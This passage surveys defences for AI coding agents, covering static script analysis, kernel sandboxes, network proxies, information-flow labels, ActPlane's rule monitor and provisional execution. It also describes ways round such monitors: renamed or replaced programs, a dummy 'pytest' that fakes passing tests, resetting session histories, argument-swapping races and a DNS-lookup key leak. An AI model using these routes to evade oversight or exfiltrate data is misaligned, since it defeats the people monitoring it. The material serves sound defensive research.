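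The near-perfect score probably overstates how well SaSh works, because the researchers derived its eight categories of bug from the same collection of scripts. The new bugs are better evidence that it works on unfamiliar code. Its false-positive rate in everyday use is less clear, because Lazarek and colleagues also ran SaSh on 119 correct scripts but report only how long the analysis took. It took under a minute for 110 of them and had not finished after an hour for three.

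The one bug SaSh missed was in an installation script that deletes a folder the user specifies. Users often want that folder deleted, so a warning would have required knowing the user's intention.

SaSh is much less suitable for stopping an attacker, because it deliberately misses some possible effects rather than over-approximating them. Almost any script could do damage in some unusual environment, so warning about every possibility would flag nearly all scripts. SaSh therefore assumes that commands usually succeed and that a command without a specification has no effects. It follows `eval`, which runs text as a command, only when the exact text is known. These choices keep the warnings useful to a programmer looking for mistakes. But an agent acting on an injected instruction could put the deletion in a program that has no specification, and SaSh would treat that program as harmless.

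More specifications would narrow this gap. In *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) propose having a language model read each command's manual and work out the valid ways to call it. Software would then run those calls in test environments and record what they change. They also describe a hypothetical `verify` command that could check whether a downloaded installer touches a private folder, with monitoring at run time for whatever the analysis can't settle. This could work well for commands with fixed behavior, but not for interpreters such as `python`.

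### When prediction is enough

Static analysis is most useful for showing that an effect cannot happen. One tool on the server that Adam and colleagues tested only produces a plan, so the harness can allow it under any policy. A rule such as "no network access" is also fairly easy to check, because the analyzer doesn't have to determine which address a tool would contact. Developers can use weaker forms of analysis before deployment. For example, the scanner in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) looks for code that can run commands or write files and recommends tighter permissions.

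This analysis requires the tool's code. Proprietary tools often come without it, and a remote tool runs on a machine whose owner can change the program after the analysis. Attestation would reveal such a change, but only if the owner supports it. A tool may also pass its work to a database or web service that the analyzer can't inspect. For instance, reading a social media post and publishing one may involve the same web domain, and the Brown prototype can only allow or refuse the whole domain.

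The choice of Rust also makes the prototype's task easier, because Rust's strict rules help an analyzer classify effects reliably. According to a figure cited by Bühler and colleagues, 93.3 percent of MCP servers are written in JavaScript or Python. Adam and colleagues expect analysis of such languages to be more conservative and to reject more valid calls.

Programs that the agent writes during a task are even harder to analyze. The harness can read their source and, just before a run, the command's arguments and current variables, which would be enough to catch the Steam bug. But no developer is available to add sandboxes and repeat the analysis, and the program may install a package with its own code or choose its next step from a web page it has just fetched. A cautious checker would have to treat such a program as if it might do anything its process is allowed to do, so it would reject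 many harmless scripts. Sistla and colleagues cite the difficulty of predicting scripts and variable expansion as a reason to run each command provisionally and observe its effects.

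## What can fixed operating-system rules block?

Every program needs the kernel to open a file, start another program or reach the network, so kernel rules apply even to a script that the agent has just written and that may be impossible to analyze. If the kernel blocks deletions outside one folder, the policy doesn't have to list the commands that delete files. Under such a rule, the Steam updater could have erased that folder but nothing else.

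A sandbox sets these rules before a program starts. Every process the program launches inherits them, and none can remove them. The rules are fixed in that they allow or block a given request regardless of what the program has done before.

### Restricting system calls and files

The simplest Linux mechanism is seccomp. A sandbox loads a small filter into the kernel, which runs it at each system call. The filter receives the call's identifying number and its arguments as raw numbers, and returns an action, such as allowing the call, refusing it or killing the process.

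Fixed rules work well for blocking system calls that ordinary programs rarely need. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, blocks 21 of them outright. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* lists `ptrace`, which lets one process inspect and control another, and `mount`, which can change the files visible to a process. It also lists `io_uring_setup`, which opens a channel that a program could use to avoid the system-call filter, because it can request file and network operations there without a separate system call for each.

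A seccomp filter can't protect a particular file. When a process calls `openat` to open a file, it passes a pointer, which is the memory address where the file's name is stored. The filter receives the address but can't read the name, so it can't distinguish a request for a README from a request for a private key.

Landlock fills this gap. It is a Linux security module, so its checks run when the kernel is about to use a file or another object. By then the kernel has already followed any symbolic links and found the actual file. A process can list the folders it needs to read or write and give up access to the rest, even without administrator rights. Older modules such as SELinux and AppArmor can enforce similar rules, but an administrator normally has to install the policy.

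Landlock can restrict more on newer kernels. According to *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), Landlock's first version had file rules, the fourth added rules for TCP ports (numbered network endpoints), and the sixth, which needs Linux 6.12, added limits on communication between processes. The paper's sandbox, also called Sandlock, won't run on kernels older than that. OpenShell requires only the third version, which added protection against emptying a file by truncation. OpenShell always enforces a baseline that hides its own private files. If it can't apply some of the user's file rules, by default it may skip them and log a severe warning, but users can set it not to start instead.

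Namespaces give a process its own view of part of the system. A mount namespace can leave out the user's home directory, so a program looking there for private keys won't find them. A program in a network namespace without a connection can't send data over the network. Containers such as Docker's rely on namespaces. On macOS, the kernel enforces a profile of permitted file and network operations through a mechanism called Seatbelt.

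Vendors combine these parts in similar ways. On Linux, OpenAI's Codex restricts file access with bubblewrap, a small program that sets up namespaces, and blocks network access with seccomp. It keeps its Landlock code as a backup. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, released in 2025, uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, with a network proxy outside the sandbox.

### Checking an argument that can change

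Some decisions depend on details that seccomp and Landlock can't check, such as whether a connection goes to a host on an approved list. A sandbox can pass the system calls involved to a supervisor, a separate program that decides whether to allow each call while it waits. Ian Goldberg and colleagues at Berkeley used this approach in 1996 when they built Janus to confine the viewers that web browsers opened for downloaded documents. Janus used a tracing feature of the Solaris operating system to stop a viewer at chosen system calls and compare each one with a policy, without any changes to the viewer or the kernel.

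However, asking a supervisor about every system call is slow. Niels Provos's Systrace, published in 2003, handled the simple cases in the kernel and sent only the others to a supervisor. It could also draft a policy by recording a program's normal run.

In the same year, Tal Garfinkel described mistakes people make in building such tools, drawing on several rounds of building one. A supervisor's own record of the kernel's state, such as a process's current folder, can become wrong. Programs can also reach a file indirectly, for instance by getting another process to open it and hand it over. Denying a request can also do damage. If the sandbox stops a program from giving up administrator rights and the program ignores the error, it keeps running with those rights.

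Garfinkel also described a race between checking an argument and using it:

1. One thread of a program asks to open a file and points to memory that contains `/work/notes.txt`.
2. The supervisor reads the name and approves the call.
3. Another thread overwrites the name with the path of a private key.
4. The kernel reads the name from memory and opens the key.

The supervisor has checked every call here, and the program still gets the key.

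Linux now has an official mechanism for consulting a supervisor, seccomp user notification. The filter suspends a system call and notifies the supervisor, which can refuse the call or let it continue. But Wang and Zheng point out that if the call continues, the kernel reads its arguments from the program's memory again, which brings back the race.

Sandlock avoids the race in different ways for file paths and network connections. Landlock enforces the path rules, so the supervisor doesn't have to approve a name that another thread could change. For a network connection, the supervisor copies the address once, checks its copy and makes the connection itself on a duplicate of the program's socket. The kernel never resumes the original call, so changing the address in the program's memory after the copy has no effect.

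Starting a new program is harder, because the original process has to make the system call itself. If a developer wants to inspect the new program's arguments, Sandlock first freezes every thread and process that could change the memory holding them. It then reads the arguments and lets the call continue. If it can't freeze them all, it blocks the call.

The supervisor may learn little about a program even from arguments it has read correctly. An attacker can rename `curl` or write a replacement for it, so Wang and Zheng use program names only as a signal for tightening the rules. For example, installing a JavaScript project's packages requires the network, but running its tests may not, so a developer can have Sandlock withdraw network access when the test program starts. If an attacker disguises that program, Sandlock may not withdraw access, but the file and network rules already in force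 still apply.

### Why the network needs a proxy

A `connect` call contains a numeric address and a port. Many websites can share one address, and encryption hides which page or account a program is using. A kernel rule that allows the address therefore allows every site, page and account reached through it. Wang and Zheng note that an agent allowed to call a model provider's address might reach an attacker's endpoint through the same address.

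A proxy can apply narrower rules, such as allowing a program to download from a site but not upload to it. To inspect encrypted traffic, the proxy must present its own certificate to the program in place of the website's, decrypt and check the request, and open a second encrypted connection to the real site. This works only if the program trusts the authority that issued the proxy's certificate. OpenShell creates a temporary authority for each sandbox and adds it to the trust settings of common tools. Sandlock inspects encrypted traffic only if the user turns this feature on.

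The proxy also has to be the agent's only route to the network. Programs usually find a proxy through an environment variable, which malicious code can ignore. When using Docker, OpenShell therefore disables networking in the agent's container and leaves only a private channel to the supervisor. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a small process called the broker intercepts the agent's socket calls with seccomp and forwards them through this channel. The supervisor checks each request against the policy and opens the real connection.

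Website name lookups need similar control. The `ping` attack on Claude Code leaked keys through the lookup alone, so a proxy for web traffic would have missed it. Sandlock looks up the approved names once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps the resulting addresses. This also prevents an attacker from redirecting the agent by later pointing an approved name at another machine.

OpenShell's rules specify which programs may contact which destinations. In an example from NVIDIA's *What is the best way to scope per-tool permissions for AI agents* (2026), the Python package installer `pip` may contact the package site pypi.org, and GitHub's command-line tool `gh` may contact GitHub's interface, but neither may contact the other's host. OpenShell records a cryptographic fingerprint of each program file when the program first runs and refuses connections if the file later changes. This stops an agent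 from replacing an approved program with its own. It helps much less if the approved program is an interpreter such as `python`, because the fingerprint stays the same whichever script it runs.

A proxy can also keep passwords and access keys out of the agent's reach. The agent holds a placeholder, and OpenShell substitutes the real key only in requests to approved destinations. If the agent prints its environment variables, it reveals the placeholder rather than the real key.

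What these rules block depends largely on their settings. OpenShell blocks unlisted hosts by default, but its rules for individual requests start in an audit mode that logs violations and still forwards the traffic until an administrator switches them to enforcement. If an allowed host has no request rules, the agent can upload data to it as well as download from it. NVIDIA warns that every allowed host is a possible route for leaking data, including credentials.

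### Where to draw the boundary

Agents differ widely in how much of this protection they use. Pirch and colleagues compared four agents that run on users' own machines and accept third-party skills. They rated sandboxing and network filtering as fully implemented only in NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a secure runtime. OpenClaw and Nanobot had no network filtering. IronClaw confined the tools it called directly, but not those it reached through MCP servers.

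NemoClaw encloses the whole agent, so all the agent's local tools are under the same restrictions. But the policy then has to permit everything that any of those tools needs. Sandlock can instead wrap each command separately, which allows narrower rules but doesn't restrict tools that the harness runs without the wrapper. Codex's sandbox has the same gap.

Read access is often broad, partly because ordinary programs load files from all over the system. In Cortex Code, Snowflake's coding agent, an empty list of readable paths lets sandboxed commands read everything except the paths on a separate denylist. That default keeps many programs from breaking, but any sensitive folder missing from the denylist, such as one containing keys, stays readable.

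Cortex Code also lets a project's settings override the user's, although administrators can enforce their own policy. An agent can normally edit the project, so any sandbox that takes its settings from the project has to protect the settings file from the agent.

### What the sandboxes cost

Startup time matters for a sandbox that wraps each command, because an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. Wang and Zheng compared Sandlock with Docker and with no sandbox on a laptop-class computer. They measured startup with `echo`, which only prints text, and normal operation with Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory.

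| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to run `echo` | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times Sandlock's |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the rate without a sandbox |
| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the rate without a sandbox |
| Small network exchange, checked by Sandlock's supervisor | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

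The Redis results show that kernel rules add almost no overhead once they are in place. The tests used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so they are a poor guide to workloads in which the supervisor has to handle many calls. The last row gives a better idea of the supervisor's overhead, an extra 35 microseconds per exchange. That is large in relative terms but tiny compared with a call to a language model, which can take seconds.

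There is less evidence about compatibility and security. Python, Node, `make` and the testing tool `pytest` all ran unmodified once Wang and Zheng gave them access to their temporary folders. The researchers also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock allowed or refused the right operations, and it passed them all. But the checks covered simple cases, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders, and did not include an attacker trying to get around the rules.

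### If the agent takes over the kernel

An agent that exploits a kernel flaw may be able to switch off all of these mechanisms. Wang and Zheng, like Sistla and colleagues, exclude such attacks, but they recommend running hostile code in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, when several customers share a machine.

Airlock, a design from Imperial College London and Microsoft, assumes that the agent has already taken over its virtual machine, including the kernel. It moves OpenShell's supervisor to a second virtual machine, and the processor's hardware isolates the two machines from each other and from the host computer. The agent's machine can reach files and the network only through two virtual devices run by the supervisor's machine. Even if the agent disables Landlock in its own kernel, its requests still have to pass the supervisor's checks.

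The supervisor's machine also keeps the real credentials and sends a log to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection must wait until its log entry is stored, because nobody can undo a connection.

Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 agent tasks six times each, with and without the separation. The average time per task rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7 percent. Local processing took a third longer, but waiting for the model took up most of the total time. Adding the outside ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds, mainly because it delayed each new connection by about a quarter of a second.

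These figures are approximate. No commercial processor yet had the isolation feature the design needs, so the researchers used a development board that imitates it in software. Both setups ran OpenShell, so the 7 percent is the overhead of moving the supervisor and doesn't include the overhead of OpenShell itself. The researchers didn't check whether the agents' answers were correct.

Airlock makes a policy much harder to bypass, but it doesn't improve the policy itself. Its guarantees don't cover an agent's misuse of services it has permission to use.

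### One policy, two uploads

The company with the confidential server inventory might use the plain policy below. Its layout is simplified, but it has separate sections for files and the network, as NVIDIA's policy files for OpenShell do.

```
Files
  read and write:   /work, /tmp
  read only:        /usr, /lib, /etc, /srv/inventory.csv
  everything else:  no access

Network
  /usr/bin/curl:    upload to status.example.com/reports
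  /usr/bin/pip:     download from pypi.org
  everything else:  no access
```

Under this short policy, the agent can't read private keys in the user's home directory, replace system programs or upload anything to an unlisted site, whichever program it runs. It can still delete everything in `/work`, because its job requires it to edit that folder.

The policy fails on the inventory, though. Suppose the report is at `/work/report.txt`:

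| Step | What the kernel and proxy have to judge | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First upload | `curl` reads the report and uploads to the approved address | Allow |
| Copy | `cp` reads the inventory and writes to `/work` | Allow |
| Second upload | `curl` reads the report and uploads to the approved address | Allow |

Both uploads involve the same program, file and destination, so a fixed rule can't allow one and block the other. Stricter rules soon interfere with the agent's job. In one test, a purely static profile blocked all the attacks but also prevented the agent from doing nearly all of its work.

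Running commands under different policies would help somewhat. Sandlock can connect several programs in a pipeline and give each its own permissions. The company could let one group of commands read the inventory but not write to `/work` or use the network, and let another group write and upload reports but not read the inventory. The copy would then fail because it needs permissions from both groups.

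However, the harness returns each command's output to the model, so the agent could print the inventory under one policy and then type its contents into a report under the other. The kernel would allow both commands because each complies with its own policy. Pirch and colleagues found that none of the four agents they studied kept the results of different tools apart in the model's context. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock controls what each stage can do but not the content that passes between stages. They also leave it to the developer to divide the work sensibly.

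Rules can also depend on what the agent did earlier. AWS has released a preview of a sandbox that uses such rules, Strands Box, for Macs with Apple chips. Seatbelt confines the agent, while four checkpoints handle its shell commands, Python code, calls to MCP tools and network traffic (Zorz, *Strands Box*, 2026). Each checkpoint applies rules written in a language called Dogwood and records events in a shared history. By contrast, AWS's earlier policy language, Cedar, evaluates one request at a time (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026).

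With a shared history, a rule can allow `git push` only after the tests have passed, or block web requests once the agent has read a folder of customer data, whether through a shell command or a Python script. But if the user grants the agent direct access to a file, reads of that file go only through the operating system and are not recorded in the history. The interpreters and network code also enlarge the trusted computing base. Marc Brooker of AWS, who explained the design, acknowledges that a bug in this code could let an agent bypass the policy.

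The company could forbid uploads after the agent has read the inventory file. That rule would stop the second upload. It would also block a harmless report if the agent had earlier used the inventory for a local check, because the history records that the agent read the file but not where the data went.

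## How can a monitor follow data from one command to the next?

Information-flow control tracks where data goes, which a history of reads can't show. Every file, process and network connection has a label that records how sensitive or trustworthy its data may be. When data moves, the monitor updates the destination's label, and checks labels where data could leave the machine or do damage.

### The order of labels

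Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) is the standard mathematical account of information flow. Most systems of the time checked each access to a file but trusted programs not to pass the contents on. Other researchers had just shown that, for systems with an access matrix like Anderson's, no general method can decide whether a permission will leak to a given process. Denning looked for restrictions that would make such questions easy to answer.

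The model consists of a set of labels, an order that determines where data may flow, and an operation that combines labels. The simplest order is a line such as Public < Internal < Secret, in which data may stay at its level or move up, but never down. If a program combines data from two sources, the result's label is the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the lowest label at least as high as both. For example, Public ⊔ Secret is Secret.

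Labels can also be sets. In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. Neither {medical} nor {financial} is higher than the other, so data may not flow between them. Their join is {medical, financial}, and a file that combines both kinds of record may flow only to places whose label includes both. A lattice is an order in which any two labels have a join and a highest label below both.

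Suppose a program computes a value from the sources a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b. The policy permits this flow if

label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) ≤ label(b)

If b's label is fixed, the monitor blocks any flow that breaks the condition. A public website, for example, always keeps the label Public. If b's label can change, the monitor raises it until the condition holds.

Denning derived the order by requiring the policy to be consistent. If data may flow from a to b and from b to c, the policy must also permit a direct flow from a to c. Otherwise a program could do in two steps what it may not do in one. A sequence of operations is therefore safe if each operation is safe, so the monitor needs only the current labels and doesn't have to reconstruct the route the data took.

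### The two uploads again

On an ordinary operating system, a monitor can apply this model with four rules:

- When a process reads a file, the process's label becomes the join of its own label and the file's.
- When a process writes to a file, the file's label becomes the join of its own label and the process's.
- When a process starts another, the new process inherits its label.
- When a process tries to send data out, the monitor compares the process's label with the destination's.

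In the server-inventory example, the inventory starts as Sensitive, while the report and the outside site are Public.

| Step | Label of the process after reading | Label of the report afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First upload | `curl`: Public | Public | Allow |
| Copy | `cp`: Sensitive | Sensitive | Allow |
| Second upload | `curl`: Sensitive | Sensitive | Refuse |

Tether uses labels in much this way. Sistla and colleagues point out that copying the inventory to a temporary file first makes no difference, because each copy keeps the label. The agent can still upload a status file it made from a public template.

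### Why label-based operating systems stayed rare

Asbestos (2005) and HiStar (2006) were new research operating systems with labels built in. Asbestos applied labels to messages between processes, and HiStar applied them to threads and segments of memory. HiStar had no all-powerful administrator account, and *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich et al.) describes the kernel as the system's only fully trusted code.

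Flume brought the approach to Linux and OpenBSD in 2007. Krohn, Yip and colleagues explain it in *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* with the example of a user, Bob, who downloads a text editor that might post his private files on a public website. One of Bob's trusted processes creates a tag for his data. Any process may add the tag to its own label, and must do so before it reads his files. After that, it can write only to files and processes that also carry the tag, and it can't use the network. Only the trusted process and others it authorizes can remove the tag, so Bob doesn't have to audit the editor.

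To test Flume on a real program, Krohn and colleagues adapted MoinMoin, a wiki with 91,000 lines of code. They changed about a thousand lines and moved the security logic into a separate module, also about a thousand lines long. The Flume version closed at least three security holes in the original, but it was 43 percent slower at reading pages and 34 percent slower at writing them.

Their comparison of the three systems suggests why none became common. A new operating system doesn't automatically get the hardware support and improvements that go into mainstream kernels. Flume does, but it runs more slowly and has a much larger trusted computing base because it relies on the whole standard system. Someone also has to adapt each application and decide which parts may remove which tags. The 2009 paper *Laminar* adds that operating-system labels are inefficient for tracking data through a program's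 internal structures.

Some of these obstacles matter less for agents. An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so slightly slower file operations are hard to notice. A language model can also draft the rules.

### How ActPlane works

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies labels to agents on an ordinary Linux kernel. It uses eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel. The kernel checks these programs before running them. ActPlane's programs run when a process starts, exits or launches another, when it opens, reads, writes or deletes a file, and when it connects to the network.

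Each file, process and network endpoint has a 64-bit label, in which each 1 marks a source that may have influenced it. These labels represent sets, like those in Denning's example of medical and financial records, so the join is a bitwise OR. If a process labeled 0101 reads a file labeled 0010, the process's label becomes 0111. This takes a single machine operation, which helps keep the overhead low.

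A rule has a source, a target operation, an effect and a reason, and may also have a gate, which is a condition on earlier events. In ActPlane's language, the company could protect its inventory like this:

```
source INVENTORY = file "/srv/inventory.csv"
rule keep-inventory-local:
  block connect endpoint "*" if INVENTORY
    because "This data may come from the inventory."
```

The first line gives the inventory file its own bit, which spreads to whatever the file influences. The rule blocks network connections by any process that has the bit, so it would stop the second upload if `curl` reads the report before connecting. But the language covers connecting and receiving, not sending, so a program that connects before reading the file might get past this rule.

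Gates handle rules about order, such as "don't commit unless the tests have passed since the last edit". This version of one of the paper's examples is for a Python project:

```
source AGENT = exec "codex"
rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
    unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
    since write "src/**"
    because "Run pytest again, then commit."
```

The gate opens when `pytest` finishes with exit code 0, which means all tests passed. Any later write to the `src` folder closes it. If the agent runs the tests, corrects a comment in `src` and then tries to commit, ActPlane kills the `git` process, even if a script started it. Without the `since` line, one successful test run would allow every later commit.

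The effect can be `block`, `kill` or `notify`. `block` stops an operation before it happens, and the agent can try something else. `kill` ends the process just after the operation, which prevents the process from trying anything else but may be too late if the operation can't be undone. `notify` lets the operation go ahead and sends the agent a message. Only `block` therefore meets *AgentBouncer*'s definition of mediation.

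In all three cases, the harness can pass the rule's reason to the model. An ordinary sandbox returns only an error code such as "operation not permitted", so the agent doesn't learn what to do differently.

ActPlane enforces only the rules that somebody has loaded. The agent can't weaken rules loaded before it starts, but a badly written rule may protect the wrong thing. Rules that match program names can also be evaded. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a custom Git client would escape a rule about `git`, although its file and network operations would remain visible. Similarly, a script named `pytest` that does nothing and exits with code 0 might open the gate in the example, unless the rule specifies a program file that the agent can't replace.

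### What the tests found

For the main test, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 software projects. Twenty concerned a single event and 18 depended on earlier events. For each rule, an agent produced five traces, or recordings of realistic coding work. Two complied with the rule, and one of these looked deceptively like a violation. The other three broke the rule in different ways:

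- directly, through a tool call
- through a script that the agent had written earlier
- through a file with a harmless-looking entry point

This gave 190 traces, 114 of them violations. The researchers replayed each one, let the tested agent continue for up to five more steps, and had a language model judge the outcome. The judge counted a violation as resolved if the monitor intervened and the agent learned of the problem and might try to comply, even if the agent didn't finish the task.

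| Monitor | Correct outcomes, of 190 | Violations resolved, of 114 | Compliant traces left alone, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 48 |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 48 |
| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 58 |

FIDES also uses information-flow control, but it attaches labels within the agent's loop and checks them at tool calls. That works if each tool has typed inputs and outputs and a known effect. FIDES can't observe what a shell command does after it starts.

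All the systems did about equally well on compliant traces and direct violations, but the three monitors that see only tool calls scored close to zero on hidden violations. ActPlane detected 77.2 percent of all violations, compared with 34 to 40 percent for those three.

Explanations mattered nearly as much as detection. Without them, ActPlane still detected 75.4 percent of violations, but only 31.4 percent of these detections led to compliance, compared with 97.7 percent when it gave explanations. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit. Two thirds of the rule clauses in the larger set of 607 policies from which the 38 came only notify the agent, and a notification without an explanation can hardly change what the agent does.

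ActPlane's score of 75.8 percent is only about 16 points higher than a monitor would get by refusing everything and explaining why, because 60 percent of the traces were violations. Such a monitor would still score better than any of the alternatives in the table. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 compliant traces, a false-positive rate of 24 percent. The rate in everyday work is probably lower, because some of these traces were designed to come close to a violation. In 17 of the 18 cases, ActPlane intervened because the translating model had made a rule too broad.

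Rules that were too narrow caused most of the misses. After the model revised its rules using evidence from the 28 missed traces, ActPlane caught 26 of those traces. This shows that the rules can be repaired, but not how well the repaired rules would catch new violations.

The judge's verdicts have some support. The researchers reviewed 50 at random, along with those the judge had flagged, and agreed with all of them. When a different model served as both agent and judge, ActPlane scored 77.4 percent and still came first.

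The test is better evidence of whether agents follow a team's working rules than of whether they can leak its data. Fewer than 1 percent of the checks in the 607 policies concern the network, because projects' instruction files mostly cover development habits such as testing before a commit.

A second test, more directly about security, used 361 workplace tasks from the OpenAgentSafety benchmark. Their instructions steer the agent toward harmful actions, such as sending out credentials or wiping a system's configuration. Before the agent started each task, a language model read the description and wrote a policy. Without ActPlane, the agent caused harm in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped it in 78 of these, or 74 percent. It also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that had been safe without it.

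In the remaining 28 cases, the harm was in a chat message, in the contents of a file, or inside a separate service such as a database, where ActPlane had no hooks. The test also gave the policy writer an advantage, because the harmful request was in the task description. With a prompt injection, the harmful request arrives later, in material that the policy writer hasn't read.

ActPlane's gains on complete coding tasks were modest. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 21 of the 217 tasks in another benchmark, OctoBench, chosen because ActPlane could enforce at least one of their requirements. It raised the score for requirements in the user's request by 9.9 points, but the score for compliance by only 2.8 points.

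The performance overhead was low. With 32 rules loaded, replaying an agent's tool actions took 1.9 percent longer and compiling the Linux kernel took 6.5 percent longer. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4 percent, and opening a file took 13.4 microseconds instead of 0.58. No rule fired during these measurements, so they exclude the time needed to handle a violation.

### Labels and event histories

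AWS's Dogwood, the rule language used in Strands Box, keeps a list of past events instead of labels. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if, within the previous hour, someone approved a sale of the same number of shares of the same stock. Dogwood can also count events and add up amounts, which labels can't do because they record only that data may have come from a source.

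A rule that depends on an agent's past actions can fail when several actions happen at once. InfoQ describes a limit of $5,000 on an agent's transfers. If the agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, a rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished yet. A rule that adds up requested transfers blocks the third.

The history also has to be complete and hard to reset. On AWS's service, it covers a single session, and a condition can look back at most 24 hours. Whoever calls the service supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls therefore applies to each session separately. The harness should choose the identifier, since an agent that controlled it could get an empty history by starting a new session.

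A history rule could block the report's upload if an earlier event copied the server inventory into the report. If the agent copies the inventory through a temporary file, the rule has to link two copies, and a third copy requires another link. Sistla and colleagues argue that such rules can follow data only over a fixed number of steps, and only if the harness recorded each step. They are describing a competitor, but their claim is consistent with AWS's service, which allows at most three conditions on past events in a policy. A label can follow data over any number of steps because each copy passes the label on.

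Histories handle approvals, limits and totals better than labels do, but labels are better for tracing data. ActPlane partly combines the two, using gates to enforce the order of events and labels to track the flow of data, but its rules can't count or add. The approaches also differ in how easily people can check a policy. According to InfoQ, rules about past events can't use the automated analysis available for AWS's older language, Cedar. Tether's developers, however, proved properties of their label policy that hold for sequences of actions of any length.

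### When labels are too low or too high

Information can move without anyone copying it. Suppose a script reads the inventory and writes to a public file only if the company owns a certain server. If it writes, the file becomes Sensitive. Otherwise the file stays Public, and another process can read it, see that it hasn't changed, and report that the company has no such server. Denning calls this an implicit flow. She proposes analyzing the program in advance to find everything it could write to, then raising those labels even if no write happens. This is rarely practical for arbitrary programs, and Sistla and colleagues say that Tether can't guarantee control of such flows.

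Over-tainting is the opposite error, in which labels spread to data that holds nothing sensitive. ActPlane and Tether can observe that a process read one file and wrote another, but not which bytes it used, so they must assume anything it writes may contain what it read. A command such as `grep -r`, which searches all the files in a folder, opens the secret files along with the rest. Such reads caused 17 of the 74 false positives in Tether's tests. Long-running programs accumulate labels in the same way. In an example from the University of Washington's *HiStar* course notes, a web server needs Alice's tag to read her files. If the same process then reads Bob's files, it carries both tags and can't send a page to either user without permission from the other.

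The model causes the most over-tainting, because everything it has read may influence everything it writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls separating these influences inside a model an open research problem. If the agent prints the inventory during a local check and then writes a new status report, the monitor has to treat the report as Sensitive, even if it contains nothing from the inventory. Here labels do no better than a rule that forbids uploads after any read of the inventory. Labels help if data moves between files without passing through the model, for example when a script checks the inventory and saves the result to a log file.

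ActPlane never lowers a label automatically. If the agent overwrites the leaked inventory with a clean report, the file keeps its label. Some older systems that Denning reviewed also never lowered a label, but another mechanism allowed a label to be lowered when new contents replaced the old ones.

A usable system therefore needs a controlled way to remove labels, called declassification. In ActPlane, whoever wrote a rule can clear its labels, but an agent can't clear labels that come from a higher authority. A policy can also name a program that removes a label, though none of the 607 policies did so. As another remedy, Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a new process without the old labels, which is safe only if no sensitive data reaches it.

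The company could, for instance, approve a program that reads the inventory and outputs only the number of servers, and treat that number as Public. The agent must not be able to change the program. The program also must not take requests that are too specific, because an agent that can choose which servers to count can ask about one name at a time and reconstruct the inventory from the counts.

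## Can a command be run first and its effects kept only if they pass?

A monitor that checks system calls one at a time, as ActPlane does, must allow or refuse each call before the rest of the command has run. If it refuses the fortieth call, the changes from the first 39 remain. Provisional execution avoids this by running the command on a disposable view of the machine. A copy-on-write layer holds file changes and a proxy holds outgoing requests until they pass a check. Because the command actually runs, the check doesn't rely on a prediction of what it will do.

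### Trying out untrusted software

The idea is older than AI agents. *Isolated program execution* (Liang, Venkatakrishnan and Sekar, 2003) describes Alcatraz, a Linux tool for trying untrusted software. Alcatraz intercepted the program's file operations and redirected every change to a "modification cache" that other processes couldn't see. When the program read a file it had changed, it got the changed version, so it ran as usual. At the end, the user saw a list of modified files, could open them in ordinary programs, and either committed or discarded the changes.

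*Alcatraz*, a later account by Liang, Sun and colleagues, gives the example of a free program that makes photo albums. The program has to write to the user's photo folders, so a sandbox that forbids writing would break it. But it might also alter the file that controls who can log in to the user's account. With Alcatraz, the user can see which files the program changed before accepting the album.

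*One-way Isolation* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2005) explains the principle behind this, which is that the program can read the real system but its writes stay inside the isolated environment. This protects the system's files from damage but doesn't keep them confidential, because a program that can read a secret file may be able to send it somewhere.

Requests to other machines are harder to hold back than file changes. Sun and colleagues suggest putting a proxy in front of each service to store the program's writes until the user commits them. If the program then reads from the service, the proxy has to respond as the service would if the writes had gone through. A proxy for email, for example, would have to imitate a mailbox that already contained the new message. Sun and colleagues built such a proxy only for files.

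Committing can also fail if someone else has changed the same file in the meantime. Sun and colleagues conclude that no system can guarantee a consistent automatic commit unless it delays or blocks other programs on the machine. They suggest running the program again or having the user merge the versions by hand.

### How `try` holds file changes

The modern version of this idea is `try`, a Linux command that Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*. A user puts `try` in front of any other command, which then runs in a semisolate, the paper's term for a partly isolated view of the real machine. A container, by contrast, normally starts with a separate set of files.

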